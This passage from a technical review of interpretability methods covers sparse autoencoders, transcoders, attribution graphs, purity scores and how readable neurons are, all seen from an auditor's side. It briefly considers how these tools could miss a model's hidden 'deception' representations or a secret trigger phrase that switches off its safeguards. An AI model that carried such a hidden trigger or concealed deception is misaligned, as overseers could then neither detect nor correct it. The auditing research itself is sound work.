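A positive α strengthens the latent's effect and a negative α suppresses it. In one example from *Qwen-Scope*, a model began mixing Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked the latents by activity and suppressed a highly active one for Chinese, after which the model answered in English. He and colleagues found latents that were active when a model refused to help hack into a computer, and used them to steer models towards refusing other requests.

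A successful steering test shows that a direction can affect the output, but not that the model relies on it in normal use. Testing only one steering strength is also not enough, since Hewitt's specially trained vector produced different behaviours at different strengths. A direction's name is most credible when the examples, the prediction test and the effect of steering all support it.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

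An SAE shows what a layer's activations contain but not how the model computed them. Tracing a latent back through an MLP layer is difficult because it usually depends on a very large number of neurons, each with its own activation function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) therefore uses transcoders. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, using a few active latents and a squared-error loss. The paper tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

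Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations. When a model completed the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of "Copenhagen" latents. The cross-layer version replaced the chain with latents in the first layer.

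They then build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active latents influence one another and the output on a single prompt:

1. They run the model on the prompt and record the active latents and the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens.
2. They replace each MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction and add an error term for whatever it missed, so that the output matches the original exactly.
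3. They hold the attention patterns fixed. The input to each latent is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier latents, error terms and the words of the prompt.
4. They calculate each contribution by multiplying the earlier latent's activation by the weight of its connection to the later one.
5. They remove latents and connections with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth as many nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by only 20%.

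For the sum 36 + 59 in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph showed several parallel paths. One computed that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, while others estimated the size of the answer. Together they gave 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the activity of the latents for "ends in 6". The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the last digit but still estimated the size correctly. Reversing the latents for "ends in 9" gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92, so the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact digits.

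This kind of test is necessary because the graph describes the replacement, not the original model. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model led to the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the model was most confident. When researchers made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to particular tokens, so an auditor may not be able to use them to find out why a model noticed one phrase in a long document.

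Shorter explanations can also omit steps in a model's computation. The Copenhagen latents activated a "Denmark" latent, and the two groups then reinforced each other, but the cross-layer graph did not show this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps that gave the same result, and common sparsity penalties favored this replacement. An auditor could therefore get a simple explanation that matches a model's answer but is wrong about how the model reached it.

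### History and public dictionaries

Cunningham and colleagues trace sparse dictionary learning to work by Olshausen and Field in 1997. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations, and found latents with specific meanings that no single neuron matched.

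The next year, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, and found that reconstruction improved predictably as SAEs grew. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

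The public dictionaries are smaller but cover more layers. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* in December 2025 and called it the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. It covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and its widest SAEs have about a million latents. The release required storing 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026 with SAEs of 32,000 to 128,000 latents for every layer of seven Qwen models. Goodfire has released SAEs for a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*).

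Auditors can also train their own dictionaries. The open-source library *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 latents per layer on a model with a billion parameters in 17 hours, using one machine with eight GPUs. Another open tool, *circuit-tracer*, computes attribution graphs and lets users change latents to see the effect. But each SAE covers one layer of one model, and training one requires access to that model's activations. An outside auditor of a closed model therefore depends on the developer for either the activations or a finished dictionary.

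Google DeepMind's interpretability team has meanwhile made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority, as McDougall and colleagues explained in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. The team is now more interested in using SAEs on practical problems, such as debugging strange behaviour, than in designing new versions.

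## Are the learned features purer than neurons?

SAE latents mix concepts less than the raw activations they reconstruct, but many are still polysemantic. It is hard to say how much purer they are, because the scores researchers use to measure purity are unreliable.

### Comparing latents with raw activations

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared SAEs directly with the models they describe. They ran labelled texts, such as news articles sorted by topic, through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. For each label, they listed the 80 units with the highest average activation, then measured the share of listed units that appeared on every list. When the labels were four parts of speech, the share was about 38% in the model's own activations and 18% in an SAE with 16,000 latents. An SAE with 65,000 latents had even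 less overlap on all five datasets.

Overlap is a crude measure, since a unit that outputs about 20 for sports and about 80 for business responds to both but is easy to read. Another score therefore measures how well each unit's activations separate the labels, from 0 (identical for every label) to 1 (completely distinct). On the news articles, the average was 0.37 for the model's own units, 0.65 for the smaller SAE and 0.71 for the larger one. The improvement was smaller on texts labelled with six emotions, where the scores were 0.32, 0.43 and 0.45.

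Better separation also made it easier to remove one concept without damaging others. Fereidouni and colleagues weakened only the activations typical of a concept, and in 38 of 40 comparisons the effect was more selective in the SAEs than in the base model. The SAEs had no such advantage when the researchers switched the relevant units off entirely.

However, these results do not show that latents are purer than the neurons of an MLP layer. The paper uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the residual stream, which would look mixed even in a model with perfectly clean MLP neurons. The separation score is also biased towards rarely active units, because a unit that responds to only one label automatically scores 1. Finally, a few labels cannot expose every mixture. For example, a latent that responded to both sports news and Korean text would look pure on English news articles.

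### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Feature splitting can make a search incomplete. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE that had split "starts with L" into one latent for tokens with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens with a capital "L". Both latents are easy to understand, and the distinction may be useful. But an auditor who found only the lowercase latent and used it to search for words beginning with L would miss "London".

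Feature absorption leaves hidden exceptions in a latent that seems to have a clear meaning, as with the "animal" latent that is inactive on dogs. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, a latent appeared to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short" because a separate latent for that word had absorbed its role. The "short" latent's direction contained only a little of the "starts with S" direction, but it was active about five times as strongly as the first latent, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching off the "short" latent affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

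Absorption lowers the L1 penalty as well as the number of active latents. Suppose the features "short" and "starts with S" have directions at right angles, each at strength 1. Separate latents need a total strength of 2, while a single latent pointing midway between them gives an equally good reconstruction at a strength of only 1.41. In a toy test with four features, an SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature became inactive whenever the narrower feature was present.

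Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and adjusting the width or sparsity did not eliminate it. An auditor might therefore find a "deception" latent that is active on most lies but inactive on phishing emails, because a separate latent represents those. The auditor would not discover this gap by looking at the examples that activate the "deception" latent.

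Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with fewer latents than there are features will blend correlated features together, a problem they call feature hedging. They consider it almost certain that SAEs for language models have too few latents and that the underlying features are correlated.

Suppose an SAE has a latent for "hospital" but none for "nurse", and that nurses appear in 30% of passages about hospitals. If the two directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, a latent that reproduces only "hospital" has an average squared error of 0.30 on those passages. Adding 0.3 of the "nurse" direction reduces the error to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, but the latent then adds a little "nurse" to every passage about hospitals, even those that don't mention nurses. An auditor would not learn that the model represents nurses separately. If the auditor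 strengthened the latent to test its effect, some of the result would come from the hidden "nurse" part.

Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss, not the sparsity penalty, and it is worse in narrower SAEs. A wider SAE should therefore reduce hedging, but it also creates more opportunities for splitting and absorption.

### Why training favours mixed latents

Mencattini and colleagues explain mixed latents as a consequence of what SAE training rewards. They describe an SAE with three quantities. The rate R is the average number of active latents, and the distortion D is the average squared error of the reconstruction. The third quantity is polysemanticity:

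P = average over latents of (1 − the highest cos² between the latent's direction and any true concept)

A latent that points exactly along one concept contributes 0 to P, and one that points midway between two concepts contributes 0.5. The "hospital" latent with 0.3 of "nurse" would contribute about 0.08. P can be calculated only with artificial data, because the calculation requires knowing the true concepts.

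Their most general theorem is that a stricter limit on P can never reduce the lowest rate achievable at a given distortion, or the lowest distortion achievable at a given rate. This holds for any data, but it is a weak result because adding a restriction can never improve the best available option. The theorem leaves open whether greater purity requires any increase in rate or distortion.

To calculate the cost, they assume that concepts are at right angles and are either absent or present at strength 1. They also assume that the SAE has no bias terms and that each latent includes a concept either fully or not at all. Now take an SAE with P = 0 that has at most one latent for each concept and never reports a concept that is absent. It satisfies

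D + R = E‖c‖₀

where E‖c‖₀ is the average number of concepts present in an input. This is because every concept that is present either activates one latent, which adds 1 to the rate, or goes unreported, which adds 1 to the squared error.

Suppose there are only two concepts, and they always occur together, on 10% of inputs. The average number of concepts per input is then 0.2.

| Dictionary | Rate R | Distortion D | D + R | P |
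|---|---|---|---|---|
| A latent for each concept | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A latent for only one of them | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| One latent for the pair | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The merged latent is not monosemantic, so the identity does not apply to it. It reconstructs the activations perfectly with half as many active latents as the separate pair, so it scores better on a training objective that rewards only low rate and low distortion.

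Merging does no harm while the concepts occur together, but an auditor may care about an unusual input that contains only one. If the merged latent's direction has length 1, its reading is 1.41 when both concepts are present and 0.71 when either is present alone. The auditor cannot tell from a reading of 0.71 which concept is present, although the model's activations still distinguish them. By contrast, when the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues merged correlated features, the model itself lost the distinction.

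Merging two concepts into one latent can reduce error even when they do not always occur together. Mencattini and colleagues work through a case with three concepts and only two latents. If concept B occurs with concept A more often than without it, merging A and B gives a lower error than leaving out A. Suppose A is present on 6% of inputs, always with B, and B is present without A on another 4%. Leaving out A gives an error of 0.06. A merged latent that is active only when both are present misses B when it occurs alone, which gives an error of 0.04.

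They conclude that how often concepts occur together matters, not their correlation, which *Feature Hedging* had emphasised. The difference is small for rare concepts in this case, because if A is present on fewer than half of all inputs, it can accompany B more than half the time only if the two are correlated.

Experiments on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions cannot all be at right angles, showed the same tradeoff. Mencattini and colleagues argue that reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or distortion requires different training data. But an auditor could also accept a higher rate. In the example with two concepts, a pure dictionary uses an average of only 0.1 more active latents per input. So the tradeoff does not rule out a pure and accurate dictionary with enough latents, though it shows that standard training does not favor one.

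### When can an SAE recover the true features?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* that a simple SAE is guaranteed to recover the true features only when they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, a layer with two dimensions stores three features. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, and features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. When the three features have strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 nearly cancel out, and the SAE outputs 0.5, 0.2 and 0. An auditor would think feature 1 was the strongest, although feature 2 is twice as strong, and would not see feature 3.

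As in the pentagon, a better way of reading the layer would not reliably help, because feature 1 at 0.5 and feature 2 at 0.2 produce the same activations. The problem disappears with extreme sparsity because almost every input then has at most one active feature, with no other feature to cancel it. The paper's conclusion that full separation is impossible "under realistic sparsity" is harder to assess, since nobody knows how many features are active at once in a real model. The proof is also for a simplified SAE with no bias terms or L1 penalty.

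Training can fail even when recovery is possible. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 features, of which 20 were present on average. They gave four types of SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, which shows that the activations contained enough information to recover the features. The other three types (JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which chooses the largest values across a batch of tokens) recovered almost none. The BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. All three still reproduced about 67% of the variation in the activations, which would normally pass as a reasonably good reconstruction.

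When some features were much more common than others, as is typical of real models, TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The test may exaggerate the problem for real models, because 20 active features is a lot for 100 dimensions. For Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers trained SAEs with 80 to 320 active latents on a layer with 2,304 dimensions. But the bias towards common features is a concern for any auditor looking for something rare.

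Cui and colleagues propose to improve recovery by changing the reconstruction loss to give less weight to errors in dimensions that seem more polysemantic, using each dimension's variance as a rough guide. On artificial data with many active features, an SAE trained with this loss recovered the features' true strengths more accurately than a standard SAE. They also tested the loss on all 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and used another language model to describe each latent and predict when it would be active. The average accuracy of these predictions rose from 76.1% to 79.8%. How much this improvement means depends on whether such scores measure purity.

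### What do purity scores measure?

Mencattini and colleagues used their theory to check nine scores from SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. If an SAE may use more active latents and make larger errors, a purer dictionary becomes possible. They therefore compared pairs of SAEs in which one had a lower rate and distortion than the other, and counted how often each score rated that one as the purer of the two. A perfect score would never do so, and a random one would do so half the time. The table gives the results for five of the scores on SAEs trained on Gemma activations. (The paper's introduction also mentions GPT-2, but its results cover only Gemma.)

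| Score | What it tests | Wrong order, TopK SAEs | Wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoInterp | Whether a written description predicts when a latent is active | 89% | 99% |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes chosen knowledge | 76% | 79% |
| Absorption | Whether latents are inactive where they should be active | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | Whether several latents share one concept | 44% | 41% |
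| Sparse probing | Whether a few latents can identify a labelled concept | 35% | 71% |

AutoInterp did worst, and Cui and colleagues used the same kind of score to evaluate their remedy. But the check relies on a theory about the purest SAE possible within each limit, and ordinary training may not come close to that. If training produces purer latents in sparser SAEs, an accurate score would fail the check. Results from Fereidouni and colleagues suggest this may happen, since the sparser of two equally wide SAEs separated concepts better.

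Korznikov and colleagues tested the scores differently, by comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones. In one version, each latent's direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point throughout training. These SAEs scored 0.87 on AutoInterp (ordinary SAEs scored 0.90), 0.69 on sparse probing (ordinary 0.72), and 0.73 on a test of editing facts (ordinary 0.72).

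This version is less random than it sounds. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with a random vector and still have 0.6 with a useful feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, was also trained without constraint. AutoInterp scores depend only on when a latent is active, so the high score is not very surprising.

SAEs with completely fixed random directions did clearly worse on some tests. They reproduced 58% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for ordinary SAEs, and scored about 0.6 on editing. But in at least one setting they matched ordinary SAEs on sparse probing, where both scored 0.70. SAEs with a fixed random encoder instead scored 0.65 on probing, where guessing would score 0.50. Among more than 70,000 latents, a few will match almost any concept by chance. An auditor who finds a latent that tracks a concept therefore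 needs to check whether a random dictionary would contain one too. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

Description scores can also miss mixtures when researchers choose test passages at random. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, but only on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably mention neither, so the description "Socrates" would seem perfectly accurate because it correctly predicts that the latent is inactive throughout.

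They instead show a language model three passages on which the latent is weakly, moderately and strongly active, and ask it to rank them by activation using only the latent's description. Guessing would succeed one time in six. They also examine separately the latents that account for the largest share of total activation, because a mistake about one of these affects more of what an auditor sees. In the typical SAE, the ten most frequently active of its thousands of latents supply 7.8% of the activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supply more than 30%.

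Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ordered all three passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, and it was not significant in two of the seven types of SAE. But Zhang and Wang found the same pattern in 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they could check latents against known concepts without a language model as judge.

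Dominant latents were also more likely to duplicate one another. In one SAE, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They were active 316 and 57 times in the sample, but only seven times together. Yet their directions were similar, and adding either to the model's activations made the same next word more likely by a similar amount. An auditor who relied on examples of text that activated them would see two unrelated points of grammar and might underestimate the importance of their shared effect. Zhang and Wang call this sharding. Unlike feature splitting, which divides a concept into narrower concepts, sharding can divide it by unrelated contexts.

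### Do different SAEs find the same latents?

If an SAE discovers features that the model uses, training it again from different random weights should produce the same latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a latent with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

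Zhang and Wang cite a much lower figure from Paulo and Belrose (2025), who found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared 30% of their latents. Different definitions of a match may explain part of the gap. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) follows Paulo and Belrose's approach, and its strictest measure requires both the encoder and decoder directions to match. Gerasimov and colleagues compare only the decoder directions, so two latents could match even if they activate on different inputs.

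The unstable latents seem to matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable ones as stable ones because the unstable ones are active less often. Removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions. Descriptions of the unstable latents were also more superficial, with 39% containing the word "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

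This is less reassuring for an auditor than for a researcher who wants to explain the model's average behaviour. A secret phrase that switches off a model's safeguards is a rare surface pattern in text, much like those that unstable latents tend to detect. It would barely affect average predictions, because ordinary text would almost never contain it. One SAE might have a latent for the phrase while another, trained on the same activations, had none.

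Unstable latents rarely reappear individually, but together they span much the same region of activation space in every SAE. Suppose a model represents positions on a map with two dimensions. One SAE might have latents for north and east, and another for north-east and north-west. The directions differ, but both pairs span the same plane. In a region with more dimensions, the directions can differ so much that no latent counts as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial features, where the SAEs found the right region but not the individual features. An auditor could therefore trust a finding about the region more than one about any single latent in it.

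Changing the width also changes the latents. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose work both Gerasimov and colleagues and Zhang and Wang discuss, tested whether SAEs find a set of units that is unique, complete and indivisible, and found evidence against all three properties. Larger SAEs contained information that smaller ones lacked, and a second SAE trained on the directions of the first one's latents could break many of them into parts. So the number of latents an auditor finds for a topic depends on the chosen width as well as on the model.

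### Can an SAE be useful without being the true dictionary?

Better training can make SAEs more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it had far fewer unstable latents than an ordinary SAE and did about as well at reconstructing activations and on SAEBench, although the doubts about SAEBench scores apply here too. *Feature Hedging* proposes an improved Matryoshka SAE to reduce the blending of correlated features.

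But a latent that appears consistently across SAEs can still mix concepts. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, SAE training favors merging them, whatever the random seed. The merged latent would then pass any test of stability. Detecting it would require inputs that contain one concept without the other. An auditor could write such inputs for pairs they already suspect, but not for every possible pair.

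Better evaluation is also possible. Any purity score should at least distinguish a trained SAE from a random dictionary. Mencattini and colleagues suggest testing on text in which researchers control the concepts, so that they know what a pure latent ought to respond to. Zhang and Wang propose an ordering test, which detected wrong descriptions that simpler scores missed. For each of 80 artificial latents, they compared the correct description with one that reversed strong and moderate activity. The correct description scored higher on their test for all 80 latents, but for at most 22 on scores based on whether a latent is active at all.

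Another defence is that an SAE can be useful without finding the one true dictionary. In the map example, both pairs of latents are accurate, and an auditor could work with either. Zhang and Wang cite an argument by Peng and colleagues (2026) that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting ones researchers have specified in advance. Even an impure latent can give an auditor an unexpected hypothesis to test with new prompts or by changing the model's activations.

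This defence works for active latents. If a "deception" latent activates on a model's answer, the auditor can investigate it with further tests and correct a misleading label. If the latent stays inactive, the auditor has nothing to follow up, even though the model may still be representing deception through another latent with an unrelated name because of absorption.

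## Can neurons be read directly after all?

Neurons are part of the model itself, so an auditor who could read them directly would not need to train a second network, such as an SAE, whose reconstructions always leave something out. Several groups argued in 2026 that neurons can be read this way. The evidence supports them on one point, that a short description fits most neurons' strong activations in recent open language models. Weak activations are harder to judge, and labeling every neuron would still not explain how the neurons work together.

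### Before and after the down-projection

Neurons owe some of their bad reputation to comparisons that measured something else. An MLP layer works in two stages. It computes one activation for each neuron, then multiplies the whole list by a matrix called the down-projection to get a shorter list, which it adds to the residual stream. Each neuron has its own column in this matrix. If neuron 1 has activation a₁ and column w₁, and so on, the layer's output is

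a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Suppose a made-up layer has a neuron for rivers with the column (1, 1) and a neuron for loans with the column (1, −1). At an activation of 2, the river neuron outputs (2, 2) and the loan neuron outputs (2, −2). Each neuron has one clear meaning, but the first number of the output is 2 in both cases, so it looks polysemantic.

Earlier work on circuits compared SAE latents with the MLP layer's output values, which come after the down-projection. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead used neuron activations from before the down-projection. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, this cut the number of units needed to account for a behaviour by a factor of about 100. They suggest that applying the activation function to each neuron separately encourages features to line up with individual neurons, but not with individual output values.

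The behaviour was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do", and the reverse if the subject is "athletes". For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 such pairs of sentences to choose the neurons and 40 more to test them.

To choose the neurons, they scored each one by its estimated contribution to the model's preference for the correct verb. The usual method, Integrated Gradients, moves a neuron's activation in small steps from its value in one sentence to its value in the other, and at each step calculates the gradient, which measures how sensitive the preference is to that activation. It needed ten gradient calculations here and can be noisy in deep models. A newer method, RelP, needs only one because it holds the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts of the model at their values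 for the current input, so that the remaining computation is linear. Where the model multiplies two quantities, RelP gives each half the credit, which keeps the total credit the same from layer to layer. The score is the change in activation times the gradient. If a neuron's activation is 2.0 for "athlete" and 0.5 for "athletes", and the gradient is 0.4, the score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit. Arora and colleagues tested circuits on the original model, without RelP's simplifications. They measured m, the strength of the preference for the correct verb, while setting every unit outside the circuit to its average activation. The circuit's faithfulness is

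(m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with the full model − m with no units)

where "no units" means that every unit is at its average. Completeness uses the same formula, except that the researchers disable the circuit and leave the other units working. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose m is 5.0 for the full model and 1.0 with no units. A circuit that gives 4.8 by itself has a faithfulness of 0.95. If m falls to 1.2 without the circuit, its completeness is 0.05.

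About 100 neurons were enough to control the behaviour, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits of SAE latents were no smaller. Tests on two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

The rest of the network still runs at its average activations, and m compares only two forms of one verb, so these numbers do not show that 200 neurons can produce a grammatical sentence. Anything that makes both forms more likely cancels out, so the circuit may leave out neurons that help the model predict that a verb comes next. The result does remove one argument for SAEs, which is that neurons need much larger circuits to explain the same behaviour. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary-learning method with neurons.

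They also traced how the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. RelP gave 257 neurons high scores, and they picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital", which matched groups that Anthropic researchers had found with a cross-layer transcoder in another model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups could change the model's answer. In most of 50 similar questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron could make the model name the state instead of its capital.

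This is good evidence that the neurons in those five groups do what their labels describe, but weaker evidence about the other 234 high-scoring neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Cammarata's second look at the early examples

If neurons are this usable, the early evidence against them needs another explanation. Cammarata, now at Goodfire, offers one as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay published in October 2026.

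The best-known polysemantic neuron is the unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now says that it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues had rejected this kind of explanation in *Zoom In*, and a V shape does not account for the whiskers in the unit's optimised images. The neuron could still have started by responding to a V shape and come to respond to the details of cats and cars later in training. Researchers could test this by showing the unit plain V shapes without a cat or car, or by looking at what it responded to early in training.

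*Zoom In* also contained the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. A car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and the researchers thought the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, which leaves little reason to call it storage. Cammarata knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. The missing readout is a more serious problem for the superposition account of InceptionV1 than the V shape, because other researchers can check the connections directly.

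Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that engineers had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the original model, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the new one, 99–100% were, although the model was no larger and had the same training data. A shortage of neurons therefore cannot fully explain why the original neurons were hard to interpret. Cammarata judged which neurons were easy to interpret, but anyone can browse the model online and check those judgements.

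Versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Where a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, a larger one has neurons for specific cars. When Elhage and colleagues gave their networks correlated features and very little room, the networks merged those features, which is closer to what Cammarata describes than the pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition* is. The pentagon shows unrelated features sharing neurons in a network with too little room, but those toy features occurred independently, whereas different kinds of car have a lot in common.

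Classifying images may also be an easier task than modeling language, which involves far more facts and topics. The retrained InceptionV1 shows that a network can have messy neurons for reasons other than superposition, but it cannot show that language models have no superposition.

Cammarata proposes that the remaining mixing comes from a process called recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends what it detects to related things during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that the network had combined a letter pattern with an unrelated phrase. Cammarata also retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, picked out the least legible neurons and followed them through training. They too had spread into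 neighbouring concepts.

Recursive generalization would help auditors because one of a neuron's meanings would give clues to the others, which would not happen under arbitrary packing. But a series of small steps can still lead to very different meanings. "Do it yourself" is close to "diy", and "diy" is close to "iy", yet an auditor who has labelled the neuron "iy" will not expect it to respond to an article about building shelves. Tracing these steps would explain why the neuron has several meanings, but it would still have them, and an auditor may not have the training snapshots needed to trace them.

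### How many neurons have one job?

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, though many also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Neurons with a ReLU have only one pole because their activations never fall below zero. Many current language models use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron computes two numbers from the residual stream, g and u, and its activation is

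a = SiLU(g) × u

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative numbers close to zero. When g is 3, the activation is about 5.7 if u is 2 and about −5.7 if u is −2. When g is −3 and u is 2, the activation is only about −0.3. In effect, g determines whether the neuron is strongly active, and u determines the sign. Positive and negative activations push the residual stream in opposite directions and can occur in different contexts, so researchers describe them separately.

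A gated neuron can therefore have two unrelated meanings, one for positive activations and one for negative, and still count as clean. That standard is reasonable for an auditor who records the sign, but it would mislead one who records only how strongly the neuron is active. The 90% figure therefore does not show that 90% of neurons have a single meaning.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before it no longer counts. The cutoff can be a percentile of all activations or a fraction of the strongest one, and the two can give different answers. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for Donald Trump whose weak activations include MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Including these activations mostly adds related topics, according to the essay, but somebody still has to decide how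 closely related topics must be to count as one thing, and whether similar idioms in two languages do.

Analysis errors can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Some passages that activated the Titanic neuron seemed to have nothing to do with ships. The neuron was often active because the next word was "boat", but the analysis tool examined only earlier words.

Cammarata included the estimate because early reviewers wanted a rough number, but advises against treating it as precise. In smaller sets of neurons studied more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. "Not an arbitrary mixture" is an easier standard than "one main job", since a neuron with several related jobs would meet it.

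Older estimates were far lower. Bricken and colleagues gave neurons in their one-layer model interpretability scores out of 14, and the median score was 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and scoring have all changed since then, so the gap between old and new estimates doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become. An independent group could help by labelling a random sample of poles under rules fixed in advance. The group behind the LessWrong account inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

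### Strong activations and weak ones

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, provide the measurements that the essay mostly lacks. The paper is a companion to the essay, and Cammarata co-wrote it, so it is not an independent check. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer contains many small networks called experts and a router chooses a few for each token.

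For every token, they kept the 320 most strongly activated of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by 2.9%. They conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are extreme, either above the 97th percentile (positive) or below the 3rd (negative).

Whether a 2.9% increase in loss is small depends on how it is distributed across tokens. Suppose the original loss is 2, so the increase is 0.058. If the increase is spread evenly, the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 6%. The average loss would rise by the same amount if 99% of tokens were unaffected and the probability of the correct token fell to about 1/330 of its former value on the remaining 1%. An auditor studying how a model usually behaves can probably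 ignore most weak activations, but one looking for a rare behaviour cannot assume that those activations contain no trace of it.

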